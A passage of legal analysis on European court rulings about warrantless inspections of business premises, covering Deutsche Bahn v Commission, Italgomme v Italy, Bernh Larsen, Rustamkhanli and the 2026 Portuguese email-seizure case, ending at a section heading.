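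In both cases Slovakia argued that prosecutors, and later the criminal courts, could check the searches. The Court rejected this because prosecutors there are not independent in the way a court is, and because a criminal trial protects the right to a fair hearing, which is a different right from privacy. Neither man's trial had finished, either. In the notary's case the government also argued that he could have complained to the police inspection service, but the Court found that this would have had neither a direct nor an immediate effect. A state that relies on later review therefore needs a court that can rule on the search itself without waiting for the outcome of the main case.

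The inspection in *Delta Pekárny* failed only the necessity test, whereas both Slovak searches failed the test that comes before it, which requires a search to be "in accordance with the law". Both Slovak cases involved criminal searches of offices that held clients' confidential information. The Court examines searches of such offices more strictly than searches of ordinary business premises, and it may be more lenient with an administrative visit to a company.

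The Court has repeatedly said that later review can replace a warrant, but in *Delta Pekárny* and both Slovak cases, the state had searched without a warrant and its later review was inadequate. Slovakia changed its law before the Court ruled on either search. Since 15 March 2024 its police have needed a judge's warrant to search business premises, and if they search without one, a court must approve the search afterwards.

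## Deutsche Bahn v Commission (2015): European Commission inspections without a warrant

In *Delta Pekárny*, the Czech government defended its inspection law by comparing it with Regulation 1/2003, the main EU law on how the European Commission enforces competition rules. Under that regulation, the Commission inspects companies without a warrant. When the Strasbourg Court ruled against the Czech Republic in October 2014, the Court of Justice was already considering a challenge by Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway company, to the Commission's inspections.

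In June 2015 the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not need a warrant to inspect Deutsche Bahn, because the EU courts could review its inspections afterwards. But the Court annulled two of the three inspection decisions, because the Commission had told its officials before the first inspection about a second suspicion that it had not mentioned to the company.

### How a Commission inspection works

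Under Article 20(4) of the regulation, the Commission adopts a decision ordering a company to submit to an inspection. The decision must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, its starting date, the penalties for obstruction, and the company's right to challenge the decision in the EU courts. In a surprise inspection, officials hand over the decision when they arrive. They may then enter business premises, examine and copy business records in any medium, seal rooms or files during the inspection, and ask staff for explanations.

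A company that refuses an inspection risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. As in *Hoechst*, the officials may not use force themselves. If the company resists, Article 20(6) requires the member state to help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a warrant for this help, Article 20(7) lets the authorities apply for it in advance, which avoids the delay in *Hoechst*.

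Under Article 20(8), the national judge may check only that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Commission's file. Only the EU courts may rule on whether the decision is lawful.

The Court of Justice had set out these limits in *Roquette Frères* (2002). A French judge had authorised help with an inspection of a starch producer, and France's Court of Cassation asked how much such a judge could check. The Court of Justice held that the Commission must explain in detail why it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, but need not hand over the evidence. A judge who finds the explanation insufficient must ask for more before refusing. Today, the Frankfurt court that refused the first application in *Hoechst* would have to ask for more information first.

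Private homes have stronger protection. Under Article 21, the Commission may inspect the homes of directors and staff if it reasonably suspects that they keep relevant business records there, but a national court must authorise the visit first, whether or not anyone objects. That court may also consider how serious the suspected infringement is, how important the evidence is, and how likely officials are to find it there. Deutsche Bahn argued that its offices should have a similar safeguard.

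### Three inspections in 2011

According to the General Court's *Deutsche Bahn AG and Others v European Commission* (2013), the first judgment in the dispute, the Commission suspected that Deutsche Bahn's subsidiary DB Energie priced electricity for trains with discounts that favoured the group's own train companies over their competitors. In its decision of 14 March 2011, which covered this suspicion, the Commission justified a surprise visit on the ground that Deutsche Bahn knew from earlier proceedings that authorities were watching its prices, so it might hide or destroy evidence.

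Thirty-two officials arrived at offices in Berlin, Frankfurt and Mainz on 29 March. Deutsche Bahn called its lawyers, signed for the decision and raised no formal objection. The officials went through paper files, some of them in full, and searched emails and other electronic documents with a list of about 90 keywords.

In Mainz, the officials found documents suggesting that a different subsidiary, DUSS, might be treating competitors unfairly. DUSS ran terminals for moving freight between road and rail. The Commission adopted a second inspection decision on 30 March and delivered it at about 2 pm the next day, while its officials were still in the building. In July it adopted a third decision, which it said relied partly on information from the earlier inspections. Officials inspected DUSS's own premises from 26 to 29 July.

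The inspectors already knew about DUSS. A competitor, which the judgment calls "T.", had written to the Commission on 16 March to complain about access to a terminal in Munich, and the Commission told the inspectors about this complaint just before the first inspection.

### The General Court's five safeguards

Deutsche Bahn asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul all three decisions, arguing that *Colas Est* required a warrant. The General Court disagreed in September 2013. In its reading, the missing warrant was only one of several defects in *Colas Est*. It also relied on *Harju v. Finland* and *Heino v. Finland* (both 2011), in which the Strasbourg Court had said that thorough court review after a search could make up for the lack of a warrant.

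The judges then examined whether EU law restrained the Commission well enough without one. They identified five safeguards:

1. The Commission must give reasons for the inspection. It must describe the suspected conduct, the market affected and the evidence it is looking for, though it need not disclose everything it knows or say when the suspected infringement took place.
2. Officials must respect limits during the visit. They may not examine non-business documents or confidential correspondence with outside lawyers, and they may not make the company answer questions in a way that would admit an infringement. They also give the company a note explaining how they search and copy electronic files.
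3. The Commission cannot use force. It must give the company a short time to read the decision with its lawyers, and may fine it only for clear obstruction or for abusing the right to object.
4. If the company objects, the Commission must turn to the national authorities, which brings in whatever checks national law provides, including a judge in some countries.
5. The EU courts can review the decision afterwards, on the facts as well as the law, and annul it. The company can also ask them to suspend the decision, or claim damages.

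Deutsche Bahn considered the right to object largely theoretical, because a company has little time to judge whether an inspection is proportionate and risks a fine if it judges wrongly. It also said that an official had threatened to shut down its IT system unless it handed over employees' email passwords. The Commission denied making the threat, and the judges replied that Deutsche Bahn's lawyers had made no formal record of it. They added that the company had blocked access to computers and email accounts until the second day, and that the Commission had not called in the national authorities.

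That episode suggests companies have some room to resist. A court order suspending the inspection is less useful, because a company that first learns of an inspection when officials arrive can hardly obtain one before they have copied its files. The first inspection in Berlin lasted only three days. In practice, the system depends mainly on the reasons the Commission gives beforehand and on how carefully judges examine them afterwards.

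### Why the Court of Justice required no warrant

Deutsche Bahn appealed to the Court of Justice. While the appeal was pending, the Strasbourg Court decided *Delta Pekárny*. Chillin'Competition's *On dawn raids and the ECJ’s Judgment in Deutsche Bahn* (2015) explains that Advocate General Wahl, who advised the Court of Justice in February 2015, thought the Czech Republic had lost that case because no court had reviewed the inspection before or after it took place. Since companies could obtain such a review in the EU courts, he concluded that the Commission did not need a warrant.

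The Court of Justice agreed on 18 June 2015. It held that Strasbourg case law allowed later review to make up for a missing warrant if the review covered both facts and law, and that the EU courts provided such review. Under the regulation, a warrant became an issue only if a company opposed the inspection, and Deutsche Bahn had not opposed it.

Deutsche Bahn objected that the General Court had relied on Strasbourg cases in which competition authorities had already obtained a judge's authorisation. These included *Société Canal Plus v. France* (2010), from which the General Court had drawn the principle that the intensity of court review matters more than its timing. According to Morais Leitão's *Case C-583/13 P Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice still endorsed that principle. Court review must cover all relevant facts and law and provide an appropriate remedy if officials have acted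 unlawfully.

### The fair trial argument and Menarini

Deutsche Bahn also relied on the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the Convention and the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter. It argued that a court had to examine the need for the inspection before officials entered, and that the company was also entitled to a full review within a reasonable time afterwards.

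In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), which concerned a fine imposed by Italy's competition authority, the Strasbourg Court had held that competition fines count as criminal penalties under Article 6, but that an administrative authority may still impose them if a court with "full jurisdiction" can review its decision. This weakens Deutsche Bahn's argument. If Article 6 lets an authority impose a penalty without a judge's prior approval, it is hard to see why it should require that approval before the authority starts gathering evidence.

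But *Menarini* also raises the standard for the later review. Wolters Kluwer argues that courts need to scrutinise the inspection that produces the evidence as closely as the fine. Lawyers also dispute whether the General Court really exercises full jurisdiction, since it often defers to the Commission on complex economic questions. This deference is probably a smaller problem for inspections, where judges mostly decide whether the available evidence supports a suspicion.

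The General Court rejected the Article 6 argument because a company can challenge an inspection decision directly, and the judges can assess the evidence and annul the decision. The Court of Justice upheld that result. A company does not have to wait for a fine before bringing such a challenge, which avoids one of the problems with the Czech system. The Commission never fined Deutsche Bahn, because it closed its investigation in 2013 after the company made binding commitments.

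The review is weaker on speed. Deutsche Bahn brought its first actions in June 2011 and obtained a final ruling four years later, which is a long wait for a company that wants its documents back. The General Court dismissed the complaint about a "reasonable time" without discussing how long a review may take.

### Why two of the three decisions fell

In *Dow Benelux v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may use what it finds during an inspection only for the purpose stated in the inspection decision. But if officials happen to find signs of another infringement, the Commission may open a new investigation and obtain the evidence again under a new decision. Otherwise a company could protect itself by keeping evidence of one infringement among its papers about another.

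The General Court therefore had to decide whether the officials had found the DUSS documents by chance, and it found that they had. Most of the disputed documents came from the office of a manager who negotiated electricity contracts with DB Energie, so the officials had good reason to search it thoroughly. Deutsche Bahn identified only eleven documents that it considered irrelevant, and the officials had copied four of them, out of about 1,000 documents copied in total. The court also accepted the Commission's explanations for four suspicious keywords. One was "NBS", a German abbreviation for the conditions for using rail service facilities, which the officials said they had not understood when they searched for it.

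The General Court also saw nothing wrong with the briefing, because inspectors could need general background. Wahl found this unconvincing and thought the only plausible reason to tell the inspectors about DUSS was to have them "keep their eyes peeled" for evidence on the second complaint. Wahl saw no difference between inspecting a company without a valid decision and using a valid decision to look for evidence for another case.

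The Court of Justice accepted that inspectors need background information, but held that all of it must relate to the subject of the inspection decision. The officials knew about the suspicion against DUSS before they arrived and then seized documents about it, which made the first inspection irregular. The inspection also breached the company's rights of defence, because the Commission must state an inspection's purpose so that a company can tell what it has to hand over. The Court annulled the second and third decisions, which had relied on the results of the first inspection.

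The Court of Justice's approach makes such a breach easier to prove. The General Court had looked for signs that officials had deliberately targeted DUSS in a particular office or keyword search, and lawyers watching 32 officials could easily miss those signs. For the Court of Justice, it was enough that the Commission had told its officials about a matter unrelated to the inspection and that they had then taken documents about it.

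The judgment had limited practical effect. The first decision stood, and so did the 2013 commitments, which did not rest on documents from the second and third inspections, as Competition Intelligence's *Court of Justice rules in Deutsche Bahn* (2015) notes. Chillin'Competition points out that the Commission could easily have avoided the problem by naming both suspicions in one decision or adopting two decisions from the start. It had almost two weeks to do so between the competitor's letter and the first inspection.

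### Would Strasbourg agree?

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission's system would satisfy the Strasbourg Court. Steene argues this most directly, pointing out that in *Delta Pekárny* the Court appeared to accept that the Czech rules resembled Regulation 1/2003 and still found a breach. Wolters Kluwer expects the Strasbourg Court to be less supportive of the regulation than the Court of Justice was, if the EU ever joins the Convention.

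The two Finnish cases also provide less support than the Court of Justice's use of them suggests. Both contain the principle that later review can replace a warrant, but Finland lost both because it had provided neither a warrant nor effective review afterwards. They therefore offer little guidance on what a sufficient review looks like. *Canal Plus* does not help with this either, because a judge had authorised the inspection.

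The best reply is that Czech and EU inspectors had similar powers, but the courts' powers of review differed. Wahl overstated this difference, because the Czech courts had reviewed parts of the inspection, though never the evidence behind it. A company that receives a Commission inspection decision can challenge it directly in the General Court, which can annul it if the grounds are too weak. The Court of Justice therefore seems to have read *Delta Pekárny* correctly on this point.

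The EU system is more vulnerable over how officials behave during an inspection, which *Delta Pekárny* also requires courts to be able to review. But under settled EU case law, their conduct does not affect whether the decision ordering the inspection was lawful. Deutsche Bahn could complain about the first inspection because the Commission had used its results to justify two more decisions, which the company could challenge. If the Commission had taken the same documents but adopted no further decision, the company would have found it harder to get its complaint before a judge. Wolters Kluwer also lists the obstacles to challenging an inspection while it is under way among the system's weaknesses.

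The Court of Justice has not moved towards a general warrant rule since Deutsche Bahn. In a 2026 ruling on email seizures in Portugal, it again accepted company inspections without prior court approval. As the law firm Freshfields explains, however, it was stricter about devices that may belong to individuals.

### How closely the EU courts check the grounds

Chillin'Competition instead criticised the Court of Justice for saying that the intensity of review was decisive but then discussing only its scope. The Court noted that EU judges may examine both facts and law, and assumed that they do so thoroughly. Whether they do depends on how they decide later cases.

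The General Court's judgment of 9 July 2025 in *Michelin v Commission* is a good test. The Commission suspected tyre manufacturers of coordinating the prices of replacement tyres by signalling their plans to each other in earnings calls, where companies publicly discuss their results with investors. It had screened "hundreds of thousands" of such calls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance*. On 30 January 2024 it inspected Michelin and other companies without warning.

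Michelin argued that the Commission had too little evidence to justify this. The judges asked whether the Commission had "sufficiently serious indicia", meaning concrete signs that give reasonable grounds for suspicion but need not prove an infringement. They considered the periods under investigation separately and found that the Commission had sufficient indicia for the more recent one.

Freshfields' *No safe harbour* explains that the judges considered the Commission's evidence for the earlier period insufficient. The Commission had no evidence from those years and relied on remarks about past behaviour in later earnings calls. The judges annulled the part of the decision covering the period before 16 January 2019, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case* (2025). Rubber Journal Asia's *Michelin wins partial win against EU over raids*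 (2025) reports that the Commission could not use information it had seized about that period. Michelin said it did not intend to appeal, while the Commission said it would reflect on its next steps.

The judges asked what evidence the Commission had and which years it covered, the kind of factual review that was missing in *Delta Pekárny*. They also accepted that an authority can find grounds for a surprise inspection by analysing companies' public statements on a large scale, without waiting for a complaint or an informer.

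The review still came more than 17 months after the inspection, and it did not make the whole visit unlawful. In *Symrise v Commission*, also in 2025, the General Court upheld the whole inspection decision against the fragrance producer and reaffirmed the Commission's broad discretion, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU General Court Clarifies Scope of European Commission Dawn Raid Powers* (2025). Wolters Kluwer reads these two cases, and a third from that year on the energy drink company Red Bull, as confirming that the need for serious indicia and the duty to give reasons limit what the Commission may order.

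All of these cases concerned suspected infringements. The serious indicia test works because judges can compare the Commission's suspicion with its evidence. It would be much harder to apply to a routine check of companies that nobody suspects of an infringement.

### Remote inspections and the revision of Regulation 1/2003

The Commission wants to update these powers, which date from a time when companies kept far more of their records on paper or on their own servers. It opened a public consultation on 10 July 2025, the day after the *Michelin* judgment. One option in the consultation document, European Commission (2025), would separate the power to inspect from the power to enter premises, and extend inspections to all business records, wherever the company stores them. Officials could then inspect a company entirely remotely, including by accessing data in the cloud, as Paul, Weiss (2025)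 explains. The Commission also considered orders requiring companies to preserve evidence, and a power to summon people for questioning.

The consultation drew feedback from 73 companies, law firms, associations and others, according to Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026). MLex's *Revising keystone antitrust law gets ‘broad support,’ EU Commission says* (2026) reports that they broadly supported more effective investigations but disagreed about the new tools, including remote inspections. According to McCann FitzGerald's *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids?*, respondents thought remote inspections could be better targeted than traditional visits, but worried about intrusiveness and data protection. They wanted safeguards including a formal written decision and a clearly defined scope.

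The Commission planned to adopt its proposed changes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*. Writing before then, Wolters Kluwer saw the revision as an opportunity to strengthen protection for companies as well as modernise the Commission's tools, but was unsure whether the Commission would take it.

Remote inspections would make some of the safeguards harder to apply. The ban on force matters most when officials are at a locked door or cabinet. Companies could also find it harder to monitor the officials. Deutsche Bahn's lawyers were in the offices with the inspectors, so they could note which files the officials opened and some of the keywords they used. During a remote inspection, a company would probably need a complete log of the officials' searches to make the same kind of complaint.

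## Italgomme Pneumatici v Italy (2025): audits that check self-reported figures

Companies declare their own income, so tax officials often visit companies they do not suspect of anything to check that the figures are right. In *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that such audits need fewer safeguards than a search for evidence of an offence, and perhaps no judge's approval beforehand. The Court still ruled unanimously against Italy, because Italian law left officials free to decide whom to visit and what to examine, and no court could effectively review those decisions.

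### Thirteen audits around Foggia

The Court dealt with 13 applications together, all from businesses in the province of Foggia in southern Italy. Between 2018 and 2022, officials of the tax authority or the Revenue Police (the *Guardia di Finanza*) had visited their premises. In each case the local head of one of these bodies had signed the authorisation.

Some authorisations gave reasons. The one for Italgomme Pneumatici noted that the company had a turnover of more than €5.16 million, had declared a low income in 2015 and had not faced a tax assessment for three years. Another company had declared an income of €502 and losses of €82,821. Officials visited a sole trader to check a tax credit for research and development. But four of the Revenue Police's authorisations mentioned only an "autonomous initiative" to obtain evidence for a tax assessment. In one of those cases, the officers'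 record of the visit showed that the audit had resulted from an anti-mafia investigation.

The officials asked for accounts, invoices and "any other relevant document", including off-the-books records. They copied the data on one company's server and visited another company on 18 days over two months. The businesses let them in and handed over what they had.

Italian law did not let the officials use force, such as breaking open a safe or a cupboard, without permission from a public prosecutor or a judicial authority. But Italy's Court of Cassation had held that an authorisation to enter ordinary business premises was a "mere procedural requirement" and did not have to give reasons. The Revenue Police did not need a written authorisation. Even if an authorisation named a particular suspicion, officials could collect evidence of any other tax violation once inside.

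### Why a visit the company accepts is still an interference

Officials had told the businesses that if they refused, they could not later use the withheld documents in their own favour and risked a fine. Italian law set the fine at €1,000 to €8,000. The tax authority could also estimate the businesses' income from whatever other data it had.

In paragraphs 77 to 79, the Court agreed that these visits were not coercive searches. It still found an interference with the businesses' "home" and correspondence, because they had a legal duty to comply and faced penalties if they did not. Modest penalties are therefore enough for Article 8 to apply, and a state cannot avoid it by pointing out that the company let the officials in. A visit that a company could refuse without penalty might be different, but the Court did not have to decide that.

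### Lighter safeguards for checking declarations

The Court's reasoning starts from the duty to file a tax return. A state that relies on taxpayers' own figures needs to be able to check them, so the Court treated the duty to provide information during an audit as a supplement to the duty to declare it (paragraph 81). Officials may look beyond a company's official accounts, because a company that hides income is unlikely to record it there. They may also inspect a warehouse or count the staff to check the return against what they find.

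In paragraph 99 the Court said that the guarantees it had looked for in *Delta Pekárny*, such as a warrant and reasonable suspicion, apply "less stringently" to on-site tax audits. In paragraph 122 it added that efficiency might justify audits without prior judicial or other independent scrutiny. It then looked for other safeguards, above all review afterwards.

However, the officials had requested a great deal of information, and the Court examines an interference more strictly when the authorities take material in bulk.

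The same reasoning could apply wherever companies must report figures about themselves to a regulator. But the Court referred throughout to tax, where states have long had wide powers, and it did not say how far the lighter standard extends.

### Choosing whom to audit

Italian law failed even the lighter standard. The statutes let officials enter business premises to assess tax and combat evasion, and a 2000 law on taxpayers' rights required visits to meet the "actual needs" of an investigation. The Court found these conditions too vague on their own but accepted that less formal rules could make a broad statute more precise. Italy pointed to guidelines from its Ministry of Economy and Finance, under which officials were to select taxpayers by the nature and size of their business and by analysing risk, using the databases available to them.

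In paragraph 112, the Court was prepared to accept that such criteria might be enough for tax audits, provided they bind the authorities. This is probably the most useful passage in the judgment for designing routine audits, because officials may not need to suspect a company of anything. They could visit because the company is large, has not been audited for several years or has declared unusually low profits.

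The guidelines were not a sufficient safeguard, because an audit was lawful whether or not officials had followed them. Since officials did not have to give reasons, nobody could hold them to the criteria. The Court concluded that Italian law allowed purely exploratory visits.

The Court also warned that selection criteria can hide arbitrary choices. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials follow the criteria unless they can see which premises officials inspect over time and which they do not. The Court did not repeat this point when it told Italy what to change, so it is unclear whether a state has to publish this information. Publishing it would still be a sensible precaution, at least where an authority supervises enough companies to show a pattern.

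### What officials could examine

The law also left the scope of an audit open. Officials could examine every document on the premises and everything they could reach through the computers there. In three of the 13 cases they limited themselves to a specific issue, such as dealings with one other company. In most of the others they asked for everything relevant to the business's taxes over several years.

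The Court objected that nobody had to say what they expected to find, and that no rule required officials to return irrelevant documents or stopped them from using them as evidence. It did not object to a broad audit as such. Borrowing from *Funke*, it called the legal conditions "too lax".

### Remedies that were late, uncertain or not binding

Italy relied on three ways to complain after an audit, and the Court rejected all of them.

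A company could go to the tax courts only to challenge a tax bill that resulted from the audit. The tax authority had until the end of the fifth year after a return to issue a bill, or the seventh if the taxpayer had filed no return. The Court held that a remedy that might become available after several years was not prompt enough.

The civil courts could in theory hear the remaining cases. But Italy's examples all concerned authorisations by public prosecutors, for which the law set stricter conditions. The law set almost no conditions for ordinary business premises, so the European Court of Human Rights could not see what a judge would review. The Court did not rule out reconsidering this remedy once Italy had properly restricted the officials' powers.

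Companies could also complain to the Taxpayer's Guarantor, an independent official in each region. The Guarantor could only make recommendations, which the tax authority was free to ignore.

These findings depend on each other because a court can review an audit only against some standard, and Italian law did not provide one. Better access to the courts would have achieved little without rules on when officials may visit and what they may examine.

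The Court therefore held that the audits were not "in accordance with the law" and did not consider whether they were necessary. It awarded each applicant €3,200. Judge Serghides agreed about Article 8 but dissented in part, arguing that the Court should also have examined the complaints under Article 6 (access to a court) and Article 13 (the right to an effective remedy).

### A checklist for audits without a warrant

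The Court normally lets a state decide how to comply with a judgment. Here the fault lay in Italian law itself and was likely to produce more cases, so the Court set out what Italy should change. Paragraphs 147 to 149 amount to a checklist:

1. The law, or practice directions that supplement it, must clearly state when and on what conditions officials may enter business premises for an audit.
2. Officials must give reasons for each visit that show how it meets those conditions.
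3. Safeguards must prevent indiscriminate access, or at least stop officials from keeping and using material unrelated to the purpose of the audit. If they come across signs of another offence, the authorities may open separate proceedings.
4. By the start of the audit at the latest, officials must tell the company why they have come, what the audit covers, that it may have professional help, and what happens if it refuses.
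5. A court must be able to review whether officials kept to the conditions and the scope of the audit, whether or not a tax bill follows. A company that thinks the auditors are breaking the law must also be able to obtain a quick, binding decision before the audit ends.

The Court accepted that a company may learn of an audit only when the officials arrive, as long as they explain it then. It asked only for "some form of simplified interim and binding review" while the audit is under way, and did not say that a judge had to carry it out. An independent body with power to stop the auditors might therefore be enough at that stage, with a court available as well.

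The Court wrote this list for Italian tax audits, and thought that Italian law already contained most of the necessary principles in general form. The list does not formally bind other states, but it shows them what the Court is likely to look for when nobody has approved an audit in advance. Whether a surprise visit to an AI developer would meet the list's requirements depends on the powers that EU law provides.

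### Copying a whole server: Bernh Larsen v Norway

Much of the reasoning in *Italgomme* comes from *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), in which the European Court of Human Rights voted five to two to uphold a tax audit conducted without a warrant. In March 2004, Norwegian tax officials met representatives of Bernh Larsen at its offices in Bergen and asked to copy everything on its server. The company shared the server with several others and rented its space from one of them, Kver. Bernh Larsen gave the officials access and passwords, but both it and Kver refused to let them take a full copy.

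The tax office and the companies compromised on a backup tape, which the office would keep under seal while the companies' complaint was pending. The tape held 112,316 files, about 41 gigabytes, including employees' private emails. Only a small part was relevant to the audit. The local office had meanwhile announced audits of the other companies. Norway's tax directorate dropped those audits but insisted on examining Bernh Larsen's material. Norwegian courts at three levels upheld its decision.

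The Norwegian Supreme Court reasoned that officials could not rely on the company to point out the relevant files, because an audit exists to check what the company has said. Officials could examine the whole server because the companies had not kept their data in clearly separate areas. If they had, officials could have looked only at Bernh Larsen's data. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this reasoning and noted that the copying was necessary partly because the companies had chosen to mix their archives.

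The Court still called the interference "particularly far-reaching", and it relied heavily on the safeguards. The statute defined what officials could look for. Bernh Larsen had known about the audit for a year. It could complain at once, and if it did, the tax office had to keep the tape sealed. Company representatives could attend when officials opened the tape but could not watch the screen, because they might have seen other companies' secrets. Officials would list the documents they wanted, let the company comment, and then delete or destroy the copy.

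As an exception to the seal, tax experts read the tape for the police in early 2006. The police had obtained a judge's order to seize it for a criminal case against a man linked to the companies. The Court declined to comment on this because the companies had apparently not complained about it.

The two dissenting judges, Berro-Lefèvre and Laffranque, thought that the law let officials review an archive on site but not take a copy away. They also disagreed with treating a tax audit as less serious than a criminal search, because they thought the risk of abuse was just as great whatever the purpose of the copying. This objection has force, since an employee's private email is no less private when the official reading it works for the tax office. The best answer is that the tax auditors in Bergen were not supposed to read anything until the courts had ruled on the company's complaint. The judgment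 therefore gives little support to an authority that copies a server and starts searching it the same afternoon. It also doesn't settle how the Court would treat the same copying on a surprise visit.

### Good rules that officials ignored: Rustamkhanli v Azerbaijan

Azerbaijan's rules were in some ways better than Italy's. The Azerbaijani tax code exhaustively listed the grounds for an unannounced audit, such as information from a known source that a taxpayer had concealed income. It required a reasoned decision from the head or deputy head of the tax authority before officials seized anything, and it barred them from taking documents they did not need to calculate tax.

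On 1 November 2013, tax officials arrived without warning at a publishing house in Baku. According to *Rustamkhanli v. Azerbaijan* (2024), they removed six cardboard boxes of papers and two computer processors, and returned them about six months later. The tax authority said that the office also held other companies' documents and that it could not tell them apart.

Norway had made a similar argument about the shared server. But the officials in Baku had taken papers and equipment without separating out what they needed, which their own law prohibited. The publisher complained, and courts at three levels upheld the audit without seriously examining whether the seizure had been lawful or too broad. The European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that the interference was not "in accordance with the law".

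As written, rules like Azerbaijan's would satisfy much of the checklist from the later Italian case. But they are not enough if officials disregard them and judges do not enforce them, so a regulator that wants to defend its audits before the European Court of Human Rights also needs evidence of how it conducts them.

### More judgments against Italy

The Court has since ruled against Italy again over tax inspections, in *Agrisud 2014* (December 2025) and *Edilsud 2014 S.r.l. Semplificata and Ferreri v. Italy* (March 2026). Edilsud had its registered office at its owner's home. Because people lived there, the Revenue Police needed a public prosecutor's authorisation, which they obtained on 31 January 2018. Two days later they searched the whole house, including the bedrooms and bathrooms, and two cars. They found nothing in the house, but one of the cars contained some documents about a client.

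The Court considered the prosecutor's authorisation no better than the ones in *Italgomme*, because Italian case law did not require the prosecutor to give reasons when a home was also business premises. This was so even though a prosecutor, unlike the head of the local tax office, is independent of the tax authority and, in Italy, a member of the judiciary. The Court found a breach and awarded the company and its owner €7,600 jointly. An outsider's approval adds little protection if the law does not require that person to assess anything, and the same would presumably be true of a judge who signed warrants without examining them.

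Lawyers from Foggia have driven much of this litigation. Mobili and Parente name two of them, Cristiano Stasi and Ornella Bonassisa, in *Too much power to the IRS in inspections*, and write that Italy's inspection rules are starting to falter under the series of judgments. In early 2026 the Court also found that the way Italian tax authorities obtained people's banking data breached Article 8 (Data Protection Report, *Tax authorities access to individuals banking data*, 2026).

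### Italy's reform and its critics

In the summer of 2025, Italy amended its law on taxpayers' rights through Article 13-bis of a tax decree. Authorisations and inspection records must now expressly and adequately state the circumstances and conditions that justified entering business premises. The rule applies to documents that officials draw up from 3 August 2025, according to *Le verifiche fiscali all’indomani della sentenza “Italgomme”* (2025), a paper from the national council of accountants (CNDCEC). The lower house of parliament, the Camera dei deputati, says in a briefing that earlier authorisations remain valid.

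The amendment deals with the duty to give reasons, but most critics say it leaves out much of the judgment's other requirements. In *Italy’s evolving tax audit rules face ECHR compliance test after key judgment*, the tax lawyers Ludovici, Iannaccone and Gianfrate (2025) welcome the amendment but point out that Italy still lacks detailed criteria for access and effective court review afterwards. In *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU*, Rovagnati (2025) also considers the amendment insufficient, and argues that parliament must act because the ordinary courts cannot reinterpret the existing rules to fit the judgment.

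These criticisms are largely right. A written reason gives a judge something to examine, but it helps a company much less if it must wait for a tax bill before it can go to a judge. When the Court decided *Edilsud* in March 2026, the Italian government did not point to any new law or ruling that had improved the remedies. But Ludovici and colleagues go too far in saying that full compliance requires a judge to authorise a visit beforehand or validate it immediately. The Court accepted that efficiency might justify omitting prior scrutiny, and asked for prompt review instead.

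Deputati PD, the Democratic Party's group in the lower house, made the opposite criticism, saying that the duty to give reasons seriously weakens tax controls. That seems exaggerated, because officials can still audit a company they do not suspect of evasion, and under the ministry's guidelines they were already expected to choose companies for reasons they could write down.

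## Imagens Médicas Integradas (2026): seizing emails and searching devices

When officials copy a company's files, they usually also copy messages written by its employees, who have their own privacy rights. In *Imagens Médicas Integradas* (2026), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may seize business emails at a company's offices without a judge's prior approval, as long as a court can fully review the seizure afterwards. It was stricter about employees' own phones and laptops, where a court or an independent administrative body may have to agree before officials look at the data.

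### Three Portuguese investigations

The judgment concerns three investigations by Portugal's competition authority, according to the Court of Justice's press release *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026). The authority suspected some companies of jointly raising the price of teleradiology (the remote reading of medical scans) for public hospitals, and others of fixing the prices of Covid-19 tests for the public health authorities. In the third case, it suspected an abuse of a dominant position in payment processing.

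Officials inspected the companies' premises and seized emails between employees and managers with authorisation from a public prosecutor but not from a judge. Macfarlanes' *CJEU confirms competition authorities' information-gathering powers, but introduces additional protection* explains that Portuguese competition law requires a court's authorisation only for certain places, such as homes, banks, law firms and medical practices. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies the conditions for seizure of business emails during competition inspections*, the prosecutors let officials take any document, on any medium, directly or indirectly related to the suspected conduct. In the two healthcare cases, the prosecutors excluded premises used for treating patients or storing confidential medical records.

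The companies argued that the authority could not seize the emails at all, or at least not without an investigating judge's approval. In 2023 Portugal's specialised competition court asked the Court of Justice whether they were right. While that question was pending, the second argument succeeded in another Portuguese case. PLMJ's *NL Europeu e Concorrencia 1o Trimestre 2026* (2026) reports that in June 2024 the Lisbon Court of Appeal declared emails invalid as evidence because no judge had approved their seizure. In April 2025 the competition court removed them from the file and annulled both the authority's charges and its final decision.

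### Why Landeck put the outcome in doubt

The Court of Justice at first treated the question as fairly simple and planned to rule without a hearing. In June 2024 Advocate General Medina advised that the emails were protected communications, but that the prosecutor's authorisation was enough.

The Court decided *Landeck* on 4 October 2024. According to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Police Access to Mobile Phone Data*, the case began when Austrian customs officers seized a package containing 85 grams of cannabis. Police investigating drug trafficking then seized a man's phone and tried to unlock it. Austrian law let them do this without prior authorisation.

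In *CG v Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (2024), the Court of Justice reasoned that a phone can hold photographs, location data, browsing history and messages. From these, police can draw "very precise conclusions" about someone's habits, movements and relationships, and perhaps their religion or politics. The Court did not restrict police access to serious crimes. But it held that where access carries a risk of serious interference, a court or an independent administrative body must review it before the police try to access the data. In urgent cases, the review may follow shortly afterwards.

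Paragraph 104 was the difficult part for competition authorities. The Court said there that later review cannot do the job of prior review, which is to prevent unjustified access. In *Delta Pekárny* and *Deutsche Bahn*, by contrast, the judges had accepted that later review could replace a warrant.

*Landeck* concerned criminal investigations and interpreted a directive on how police handle personal data. But the Court read that directive in the light of Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, which also apply to competition inspections, and a work mailbox can contain private information too. The Court therefore took the exceptional step of reopening the Portuguese cases before its Grand Chamber. Julian Nowag, a competition law scholar, said in *EU court adviser backs email searches in antitrust probes, with privacy guardrails* (Courthouse News, 2025) that requiring a judge's approval would be "a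 significant shift" in EU competition law.

### Medina's second opinion

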